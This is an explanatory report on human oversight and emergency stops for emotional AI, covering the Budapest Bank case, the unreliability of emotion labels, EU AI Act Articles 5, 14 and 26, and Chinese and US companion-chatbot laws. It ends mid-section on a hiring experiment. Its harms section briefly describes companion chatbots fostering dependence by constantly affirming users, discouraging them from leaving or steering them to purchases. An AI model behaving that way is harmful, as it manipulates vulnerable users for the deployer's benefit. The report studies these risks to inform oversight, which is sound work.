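# Human Oversight and Emergency Stops for High-Risk Emotional AI

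## What emotional AI is and which harms oversight is meant to catch

Emotional AI is artificial intelligence that infers what people feel from their face, voice, body or words, or that holds emotional conversations with them. It grew out of affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab founded in 1997. *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) describes how early systems used simple rules and a handful of basic emotions. Current systems are neural networks, and increasingly they are general-purpose large language models. Call centres, schools, clinics and makers of companion apps use them. Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, monitors such a system and has the power to intervene. Whether this prevents any harm depends a good deal on what the overseer can see.

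### One call, from voice to decision

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer-service calls, and software analysed the new recordings every night. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a case summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, describes how the software ranked clients by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees used the ranking to choose which clients should be called back. The process from recording to call back has five steps, and a person could intervene at each.

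1. Signal: the bank records the caller. A person can decide here that some calls go unanalysed, and callers can object, provided that someone has told them about the analysis.
2. Features: software reduces the recording to measurements. In this case they were speech rate, volume, pitch and the length of pauses, according to Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022), a legal guide whose Hungarian chapter comes from the law firm CMS. A person who knows that the caller has a speech impediment can discard the measurements.
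3. Label: a model turns the measurements into a claim about the caller, such as "angry". This step is affect inference. A person can listen to the recording and disagree.
4. Score: the software attaches a number to the claim and sorts callers by it. A person can choose the cut-off, or look below it.
5. Action: somebody rings the caller, or nobody does. A person can override the recommendation, which means rejecting it in that one case.

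Budapest Bank left the last step to its employees but gave them little information to work with. The developer kept the details of the analysis as a trade secret, and the bank did not know which characteristics determined the ranking. Staff could replay calls, since the software kept recordings for 45 days. It is unclear how much the ranking mattered. According to the official summary, employees chose clients based on the results, but the CMS lawyers write that the bank picked clients for call-backs at random.

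In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank about €650,000. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), another law firm's commentary, notes that the authority stressed how poorly the tool predicted emotions. The authority's main evidence was that the software found no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases. The CMS lawyers suggest a more favourable reading, in which identifying even a tenth of the angry or desperate customers would be a real benefit. Neither reading establishes how accurate the tool was. Most calls to a bank are presumably unemotional, so a high share of blanks could be correct, and the figure does not show whether the labels on the remaining 8% were right.

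The bank kept a human in the loop, meaning that nothing happened to a client until an employee acted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. SoftBank, the Japanese technology company, has developed a tool that allows only the second arrangement. Trade Magazin's *AI already pays attention to feelings in customer communication* describes how the tool softens an angry caller's voice in real time, so that the call-centre worker hears the same words in a calmer tone. Nobody could approve each adjustment before the worker hears it, so an overseer could at most listen in on some calls and switch the tool off.

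### Reading emotions and conversing emotionally

Budapest Bank's software produced a list, whereas a companion chatbot, which people use for continuing emotional company, produces almost only replies. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from a spring school at Sorbonne University, treats both as emotional AI. Grouping them makes sense because many products now do both jobs. A reply can only be comforting if it fits the user's mood, so a system that converses emotionally has to infer emotion somehow. Older designs classified the emotion first and then responded in a separate stage. A large language model can do both at once. If a user types "I'm fine, don't worry about it", the warmth of the model's reply depends on an implicit reading of those words.

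This makes the overseer's work harder. The bank had a ranked list that someone could inspect and dispute. In a chatbot the inference may never appear as a label anywhere, and a mistaken one shows only as a reply that is slightly off. (The legal categories don't follow the technology here either: the EU AI Act's "emotion recognition system" covers only inference from biometric data, which typed text generally is not.)

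### Why an emotion label is hard to check

To check whether an emotion label is right, an overseer needs something to compare it with, and that is hard to find. The classic statement of this difficulty is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They tested the common view that facial expressions reveal six emotions, for example that a scowl reveals anger, a frown sadness and a smile happiness.

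To be useful for diagnosis, a facial expression has to be reliable (angry people usually make it) and specific (people who aren't angry usually don't). The review cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in an average of about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. That is better than chance, but a system that relied on the textbook scowl would miss most anger. The reviewers could not give an overall figure for specificity because most studies never reported how often the face appears without the emotion. In one discouraging case, the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes, appeared on only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

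Scientists disagree about how to interpret these numbers. Defenders of the basic-emotion approach hold that each emotion has a core facial pattern, which social rules and self-control then modify. Critics think the variation is part of emotion itself, since an angry person may scowl, smile or go blank depending on the situation. An overseer need not take sides, because even prominent defenders of basic emotions reject the one-to-one match between a set of muscle movements and a feeling that a bare label on a screen suggests.

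The review also identifies a deeper, circular problem. To test whether scowls reveal anger, researchers must first know who is angry, but no measurement of the body or brain identifies an emotion reliably across studies. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Researchers therefore rely on their own judgement, an observer's or the participant's. Self-report is also flawed, because some people cannot put their feelings into words. Better sensors won't solve the problem, because even software that detected every frown perfectly would not establish that anyone was sad.

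Developers can also hire actors and treat the emotion they intend to show as the correct label. SoftBank's developers did something like this when they enlisted actors to simulate shades of anger. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports an analysis of photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 emotion categories, the actors' facial expressions were moderately consistent and distinctive for only three (fear, happiness and surprise). A model trained on actors may learn how people perform anger, which may not be how a tired customer sounds on the phone.

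### How accurately models and people judge emotion

Published accuracy figures look contradictory until one asks what each study counted as the right answer.

Most tests of multimodal models, which take in video and sound as well as text, compare the models' answers with observers' judgements. In *From Surface to Depth*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on short video clips. An automated process labelled the clips, and trained volunteers then checked and revised the labels. GPT-5.6-Luna, which had no access to the sound, matched the label 52% of the time. Gemini-3.6-Flash and Qwen3-Omni, which did have access, reached 59% and 63%, and a small model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 71%. Every model scored below 40% on an earlier benchmark, *MME-Emotion* (2025), but the two tests are too different for the scores to measure progress. In *E³mo-Bench*, Gao,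 Jia and colleagues (2026) also asked what a clip makes its viewers feel, which is closer to what a chatbot has to predict about its user. GPT-5.4 answered 58% of those questions correctly, where guessing would give 40%. Newer models will probably do better on all of these tests, which would mean that they agree with observers more often.

Models already look strong against individual people on tests of reading emotions. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compares GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with thousands of people on two tests of identifying what a pair of photographed eyes expresses. The model did better at every level of ability, though its lead narrowed among the best human scorers, and the pooled answers of many people beat it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also outscored people with formal training in psychology on a standard test of emotional understanding.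 Unlike these tests, a call to a bank has no answer key for checking a model's reading of the caller's emotions.

Scores drop when the correct answer comes from the person who had the feeling. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social-media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Human annotators and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. The models scored 0.40 and the people about 0.3 on F1, which combines how many of the emotions were found with how many of the labels were correct, and where 1 is perfect. The models did better because they found more of the emotions the writers had marked (50%, against 24% to 29% for people). When a model named an emotion, the writer agreed only 38% of the time, close to the rate for human annotators.

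*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) is probably the most relevant study for a call centre. It trained models on observers' ratings of speech, then tested them against what speakers said about themselves. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On one set of unscripted monologues, the audio model's agreement on activation (how calm or excited someone is) was 0.48 with observers but 0.03 with the speakers themselves. For valence (how negative or positive someone feels), most models' agreement with speakers was around 0.3.

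Human observers did no better than the models on those monologues. Agreement between their ratings and the speakers' was roughly zero for activation and 0.3 for valence. Budapest Bank's tool relied on speed, volume and pitch, the sort of cues listeners use to judge activation. So an employee who replays a call and hears anger has confirmed that the caller sounds angry to others. That may be enough if the bank wants to know how the call came across. It is weak evidence of what the caller felt, and asking the caller would be better.

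When speakers talked about things that mattered to them personally, the best model's agreement on valence rose to between 0.7 and 0.8. However, a language model estimated which passages were personally significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its estimates, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Counting hits and misses

A few terms let us describe a detector's mistakes exactly. In a hypothetical example, software screens 1,000 calls for anger, and every caller later says truthfully whether they were angry.

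| | Caller was angry | Caller was not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the call | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Software did not flag it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 60 of 100 angry callers (60%). Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, here 60 of 150 (40%). This last figure describes the alerts the overseer has to review, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

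The software's overall accuracy in the table is 87%, which seems good but obscures the 40 angry people it missed. Flagging no calls would give an accuracy of 90%. Real detectors can have a similar imbalance between specificity and sensitivity. *SENSE-7* (2025) describes a model that estimates how empathic users find an AI's replies. Averaged over the levels of its rating scale, the model's specificity was 0.83 and its sensitivity was 0.29.

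An employee who calls back flagged callers sees only the top row of the table. After enough calls, the employee could estimate the positive predictive value quite well, but not the sensitivity, because the employee never sees the 40 angry callers in the bottom row.

### Five kinds of harm, and what an overseer would have to see

An overseer of emotional AI needs to look for five kinds of harm: wrong labels, errors that affect some groups more than others, harmful actions based on correct labels, missed distress, and manipulation or dependence. Detecting each kind requires different evidence, and an ordinary alert screen provides very little of it.

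A wrong emotion label is the mistake people usually have in mind. The CMS lawyers give the examples of a customer who speaks fast from nerves and one who falls silent because a visitor has distracted them. To notice such a mistake, the overseer needs the original signal and some context that the model lacked, such as the reason for the call. Ideally, the observed person (the one whose emotions the system infers) can also dispute the label. An overseer who sees only "angry, 87%" has no basis for disagreeing, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes them likely to accept the label.

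A single case cannot reveal unequal errors between groups. To find them, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must compare error rates across groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each group and what those people felt. Deployers have good reason to check, because people from different backgrounds can read the same expression differently. Western researchers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. In the study of social-media posts, annotators who shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author scored 0.32 on F1, while those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The gap is small and concerns human readers, so it cannot replace testing a particular product, but it suggests that an overseer from a different background will be slightly worse at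 checking the labels that most need checking.

A correct label can still lead to a harmful action. If the caller really is furious, a company could use that knowledge to ring back and apologise, but it could also send the caller to the end of the queue or mark down the employee who took the call (Budapest Bank did use its analysis to rate staff). Uğuz (2025) argues in *To Regulate or to Be Regulated?* that detected emotions expose personal weaknesses that others can exploit to steer a person's decisions, even when that person knows about the intrusion. Much of the Hungarian authority's case against the bank would have stood even if the software had been perfect, because clients were not told about the analysis and could not object to it. An overseer who only confirms labels will approve all of these cases, so overseers also need to see what happened to the person afterwards and who benefited.

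Missed distress produces no alert. An overseer can find it only by sampling cases the system did not flag, or by learning of it later from a complaint, a relative or a clinic. In the voice study, models detected negative feeling best when people talked about what mattered to them. In passages of low personal significance, agreement on the monologues fell to near zero, and a desperate person may well spend a call talking about a card fee. Software can also make a human miss distress. A worker using SoftBank's filter hears a calm voice, so if the caller was shouting from panic, the filter has hidden that cue from the only person on the call who might have acted on it.

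Manipulation and dependence build up over weeks, through messages that each look kind. Chavan and colleagues argue that companion chatbots contribute to this by being available at all hours, affirming their users and rarely challenging them. They also mention that users of the companion app Replika reported grief when the company altered or removed features. Their paper offers arguments and examples but no new data. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) provides experimental support for one part of the mechanism. Participants rated texts by a language model as showing more understanding of feelings than texts by people (4.08 against 3.56), whichever of the two they believed had written them. However, the researchers excluded almost a third of their 931 recruits, mostly for misremembering the instructions, and ratings of single texts do not show that users become dependent.

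To notice dependence, an overseer would need to see the user's history with the system, including how often and at what hours they return, whether they mention seeing less of other people, and whether the replies discourage them from leaving or steer them towards a purchase. Because that history consists of the user's most private conversations, a deployer who wants to catch this harm has to decide how much of it the overseer should read.

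## What the law bans, permits and requires

Before appointing anyone to oversee an emotional AI, a deployer has to ask whether the law bans the use, then whether the law treats it as high-risk, and only then who owes which duty of oversight and from what date. The ban comes first because oversight cannot make a banned use legal. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some software that predicts crimes but exempts tools that support a human assessment of verifiable facts. Its ban on inferring emotions has no such exception, so an employer who pays a trained person to check every emotion label still breaks the law.

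The Act's emotion rules cover systems that read emotions from people's bodies. China and several American states have instead written rules for companion chatbots, so the same product can be subject to detailed duties in one place and very few in another.

### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, and both the ban and the high-risk rules depend on this definition. Biometric data come from measuring a body or its behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, include faces, voices, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm in this category, but not the content of what someone types.

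A text-only chatbot that infers sadness from the words "I'm fine, don't worry about it" is not legally an emotion recognition system. It would become one if its maker also had it infer sadness from how long the user hesitates between keystrokes.

The Commission reads "emotion" broadly, so a company cannot avoid the rules by saying that its system detects an angry attitude instead of anger. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions because the Act treats them as physical states. Detecting an expression is not emotion recognition either. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but using software to infer that they are happy is emotion recognition.

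It is unsettled whether data must allow someone to identify a specific person to count as biometric under the AI Act. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has this condition, and the Commission thinks the AI Act drops it. But the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, points out that under the Act's recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court followed the recital, software that detects anger in the voices of people it cannot identify might fall outside both the ban and the high-risk rules. A deployer would be unwise to count on that, since regulators will probably start from the Commission's reading.

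### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It binds both the deployer and the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The ban exists because the imbalance of power leaves employees and students badly placed to refuse.

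The Commission broadly interprets the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education. A workplace can be a car or a video call, and the ban covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes vocational schools and admissions tests. A student may practise a language at home with an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require students to use it. Under a narrow exception for training, a call centre may let employees practise with emotion recognition if the results never reach HR and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

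Both exceptions are narrow. For therapeutic uses, the medical exception requires a medical device with a CE mark, the label that declares conformity with EU product rules. It can cover tools that assist employees or students with autism or improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf, but not software that monitors employees for burnout or depression, even if the aim is to help them. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, so it does not allow systems meant to prevent theft.

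In one of the Commission's examples, an employer may measure stress or lost concentration in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals, where a lapse would create a specific danger. The employer may not use the data to judge that person's performance. The employer must also show that no less intrusive method would work, and must limit how long the system runs and whom it covers. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand as one safeguard.

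Some cases remain unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function, or software that predicts from an employee's face whether they intend to resign. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, although the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering both. Member states may pass stricter rules that favour workers.

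Outside work and education, a deployer still has to check its system against the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These bans do not depend on biometric data, so they can apply to a companion chatbot that only exchanges text.

### High-risk systems

An emotion recognition system that isn't banned will usually be high-risk, because point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, names emotion recognition. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include software that screens a concert crowd for aggression and police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". A smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood is also high-risk, even if nobody else sees the results. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, but none of the Commission's emotion recognition examples relies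 on an exemption.

These guidelines are not law and were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the duties that follow from a high-risk classification, including human oversight.

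### Article 14, point by point

Article 14 sets the oversight requirements for high-risk systems. It has five paragraphs in the European Commission's online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is running. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

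Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The article asks for awareness. It does not ask for evidence that aware overseers rely on the machine any less.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Budapest Bank's staff, who did not know what determined the ranking, would have struggled here.
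- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A safe state is one in which the halt itself puts nobody at further risk. This is easy to arrange for a tool that ranks phone calls, since employees can go on answering the phone without it. It is much harder for a chatbot talking with someone in despair, because sudden silence could itself do harm. Article 14 does not specify what a safe halt would look like in that case, so whoever designs the stop has to decide.

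Article 14 gives all these powers to the people whom the deployer has assigned to oversight, and none to the person being observed. A caller who knows that the software has mistaken nerves for anger has no power under Article 14 to stop it.

Article 14(5) requires two competent people to confirm a result separately before the deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in CCTV footage. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not require two people to confirm emotion recognition results.

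This is less of a loss than it appears. When two reviewers compare a face with a passport photograph, the second may well catch the first one's mistake, but a second person listening to an angry-sounding call can confirm only how the caller sounds, not whether the caller is angry.

### What the deployer owes, and from when

Article 14 mostly covers how providers build systems, but a stop button is useless without someone competent to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises the other main duties, which are to monitor the system and, if a risk appears, to inform those concerned and suspend use. This last duty goes further than Article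 14 because it obliges the deployer, in some circumstances, to stop a system that the overseer would otherwise only be able to stop.

According to The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.26*, deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers when they use such a system in the workplace. If the GDPR requires it, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they process.

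The law mainly gives the observed person a right to information. Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. Another part of Article 50 requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Notice does not let people stop the system, but a caller who knows about the analysis can hang up or object to it under data protection law. Budapest Bank's clients were not told, so they did not have that chance. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only after they are made.

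| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep emotion recognition out of work and education (Article 5) | Provider and deployer | February 2025 |
| Tell people that emotion recognition is operating (Article 50) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Build the system so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign a competent overseer, monitor the system, suspend it if a risk appears (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |

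The last two dates are new. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. For high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products that other EU safety laws regulate, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a still later date of 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the duty to inform people, as the law firm COBALT stresses in *Digital omnibus on AI*.

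A company that infers its customers' anger must already tell them so, but the AI Act's requirement to have an overseer and a way to stop the system starts sixteen months after that duty, in December 2027. The company still has to obey the GDPR, under which the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank.

### China's rules for human-like AI

China regulates emotional companionship services, whatever data they use. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), five government bodies published the Interim Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction, whether by text or voice, but exclude customer service. The Chinese rules would therefore cover a text-only companion but not software like Budapest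 Bank's, which is roughly the reverse of the EU's position.

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes an English translation. Four of the articles concern intervention and stopping.

Under Article 13, a provider that discovers a user has developed extreme emotions must promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major loss of property, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To comply, a provider has to infer emotions somehow. Chinese law thus relies for safety on an inference that European law treats as a source of risk.

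China's Article 19 gives users their own stop control. When a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, by voice or by typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to hold them back. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equivalent. The comparison slightly favours China, though, because someone using a companion app is taking part in the exchange, while someone calling a bank may not know that there is anything to stop.

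Articles 20 and 24 deal with stopping the whole service. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers major security risks must take measures such as restricting functions or ceasing to serve users, and must keep records. Article 20 requires providers to warn users before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they could not warn them. Article 20 does not cover altered or removed features, which caused the grief that Replika's users reported.

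The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins, for violations that endanger life and health and cause harm. In serious cases, the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

### Should a human have to take over in a crisis?

China's December 2025 draft went further than Article 13 now does. It would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. The final text omits this requirement, which Singer and Sheehan (2026) called striking and logistically complicated in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

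There is a reasonable case for the duty. A chatbot that has agreed with a user for weeks may be contributing to the problem, and a human takeover removes it from the conversation at the most dangerous moment. A person can ask what the user means, judge how urgent the danger is and take responsibility for what happens next. A takeover also provides a safe state, since the chatbot stops but the user still has somebody to talk to.

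The scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, raises the best objection, which is that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make the crisis worse. Users who expect such an intrusion might also stop mentioning suicide, which would make it harder to identify the people the rule was meant to help.

If a detector with a specificity of 99% screened 100,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless, false alarms would send a human into about 1,000 conversations that did not need one. To limit false alarms, the draft required a clear mention of self-harm, but software still has to distinguish a clear mention from other text, such as a song lyric.

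Under the rule that survived, the emergency contact may be the wrong person to call, and a trained stranger would sometimes be safer than a relative. EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, describes a related case in *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). Some schools tracked students' searches about sexual orientation and gender identity, supposedly to prevent self-harm among other things, and the tracking revealed those students' orientation to parents and administrators who might be hostile.

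None of these arguments is based on a comparison of outcomes for users with and without a takeover, so confidence on either side seems premature. The most promising approach is probably for the chatbot to offer to bring in a human and do so if the user accepts. This avoids the shock Daum describes, but it doesn't help a user who refuses. The final Measures allow this approach because they require assistance without specifying who provides it.

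### Companion laws in the United States

American states rely more on disclosure and lawsuits. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referring them to a crisis service. The law also requires a reminder to take a break after three hours of use, but only for users the operator knows to be minors. Users harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

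From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The figure leaves out crises the software missed, so an operator whose chatbot missed half of all crises would report fewer referrals.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol with referrals. Providers must remind every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general enforces the law. According to Duball, a range of state legislatures had passed similar laws on disclosure and user safety by July 2026. A provider with users across the country therefore has to check its crisis protocol, reminders and reports against each state's law.

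Neither California nor New York requires a human to read or join a conversation. A provider can meet the crisis duty with an automatic message that gives a phone number.

### Four uses classified

| Use | Does the EU ban it? | Is it high-risk in the EU? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring call-centre employees' anger from their voices | Yes, except for training that cannot affect their jobs | The ban settles the matter | Do not use it |
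| Inferring call-centre customers' anger from their voices | No | Yes | Inform callers now; overseer and stop control from December 2027 |
| Detecting a driver's drowsiness | No, because fatigue is a physical state | Not as emotion recognition | No Article 14 duty on this ground; vehicle safety rules may apply |
| Text-only companion app | No, unless it harmfully manipulates or exploits users | Not as such | Disclose that it is an AI; follow Chinese and state companion laws where they apply |

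The first two uses can occur in the same phone call, since one recording contains both voices. The European Commission says that shops watching for suspicious customers must have safeguards and must not track their employees. By the same logic, a call centre should analyse only the caller's voice. The ban would now rule out Budapest Bank's use of the analysis to rate its staff. SoftBank's filter for angry voices is less likely to be banned, because the Commission says the ban does not cover helping employees to cope with angry customers. The filter would still be high-risk if it infers anger from the caller's voice.

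The drowsiness detector falls outside the definition of emotion recognition only while it looks for drowsiness. If a haulage company used the same camera to infer whether its drivers were irritable, it would be inferring employees' emotions and would need the safety exception.

Companion apps are the hardest to classify because many now speak. The European Commission writes in its draft that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but that some might be if their providers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A model that answers a trembling voice gently may never produce a separate emotion label, and its provider could maintain that it only holds conversations. That claim would be hard to believe if the provider advertised that the app can hear how users feel.

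### Banning or overseeing

EPIC thinks governments should ban emotion recognition everywhere instead of classifying it. Human oversight affects its two main arguments very differently.

One of EPIC's arguments is that the technology does not work. EPIC relies heavily on the review by Barrett and colleagues, and adds evidence of bias, including systems that rate Black people's faces as more aggressive than white people's with identical expressions. It also cites a test by the news organisation ProPublica of an aggression detector sold to American schools. Cheering, loud laughter and coughing set off the detector, which its developer had trained in a Dutch pub district.

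This argument is strong against particular products but overstated as a general claim. The review covered only faces, and it did find a weak link between faces and emotion. Voice models have shown some promise when people speak about topics that matter to them. Oversight could in principle help here, if overseers can catch the wrong labels.

EPIC also argues that, even if the labels are right, constantly inferring people's feelings invades their privacy and discourages them from expressing themselves, and that employers and schools can use the data for new purposes. Students cannot freely consent to this monitoring, it says, and less invasive methods can address the same problems, so a school worried about distressed students could hire counsellors. An overseer who corrects labels does not address these objections, and may add to the intrusion by listening to the recordings.

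The argument for regulating emotional AI rather than banning it entirely is that a total ban would forfeit its benefits. The European Commission mentions suicide prevention, the detection of depression, and support for people with autism, and it does not apply the workplace ban to voice monitors that analyse emergency calls. It does not show that current systems deliver these benefits reliably. But a ban in all contexts would treat someone who chooses a tool to help them understand other people's expressions the same as an employee monitored by a camera, although their positions are very different. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the EU's data protection bodies took a middle position, calling for a ban on inferring emotions with exceptions for well-specified health or research uses.

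The Act restricts emotion recognition based on imbalances of power, protecting people who cannot easily refuse an employer or a school. The Commission, like EPIC, also cites limited reliability and lack of specificity as flaws of the technology, but these cannot explain where the Act draws the line, since it permits companies to use emotion recognition on customers.

On that reasoning, a bank's callers are a difficult case because they need the bank's help and may have no other way to get it, and the bank could ask them whether they are satisfied. The bodies that wanted a broader prohibition seem to have the better argument here. The AI Act instead protects these callers with a notice and an overseer, but guarantees only the notice until December 2027.

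## How well people catch errors and repair harm

How well an overseer can protect a bank's callers depends on two skills, and an overseer may have one without the other. The first is spotting wrong outputs, such as an "angry" label on someone who is merely nervous. The second is repairing an interaction that has gone wrong, for instance by taking over a chat in which the software has infuriated a customer. Most experiments on spotting errors come from hiring, lending, medicine and lie detection, so applying their results to emotion labels requires some care. The main evidence on repair in this section is a large field experiment in online shopping.

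### Accepting wrong labels and rejecting right ones

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of AI in psychological practice. In a commission error, a clinician follows the software's wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Overseers of emotional AI are prone to both. For example, they may fail to act when the software misses someone's distress and so gives no alert.

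People can also reject correct advice. This is called under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of machine advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An overseer who rejects many outputs may still lack that ability.

The hypothetical software that screened 1,000 calls for anger shows why. It flagged 150 callers, of whom 60 were angry. Suppose an overseer reviews the 150 alerts and rejects 50. The table shows how a fairly skilled overseer might do, using the names that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives to the four outcomes.

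| | Alert was right | Alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts it | 55 (correct adherence) | 45 (detrimental adherence) |
| Overseer rejects it | 5 (detrimental override) | 45 (corrective override) |

Of the 100 alerts that remain, 55% are right, up from 40% before the review. An overseer who rejected 50 alerts at random would have the same override rate, one in three, but would throw out about 20 right alerts and 30 wrong ones, so still only 40% of the remaining 100 would be right. A deployer therefore can't prove that oversight works by pointing to frequent overrides, unless somebody knows which of the rejected alerts were wrong.

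### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had more than 500 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. A "generic" model used both, and strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

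Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third decided alone, a third got advice from the fair model, and a third got advice from the generic one. They could see how the AI graded each characteristic, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned everyone with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

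Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as often as their colleagues followed the fair one. Neither group followed its model closely. Even when the AI rated an applicant two grades ahead, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its ratings.

The generic model still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model did not show this preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. Italian applicants were also at a disadvantage under the generic model.

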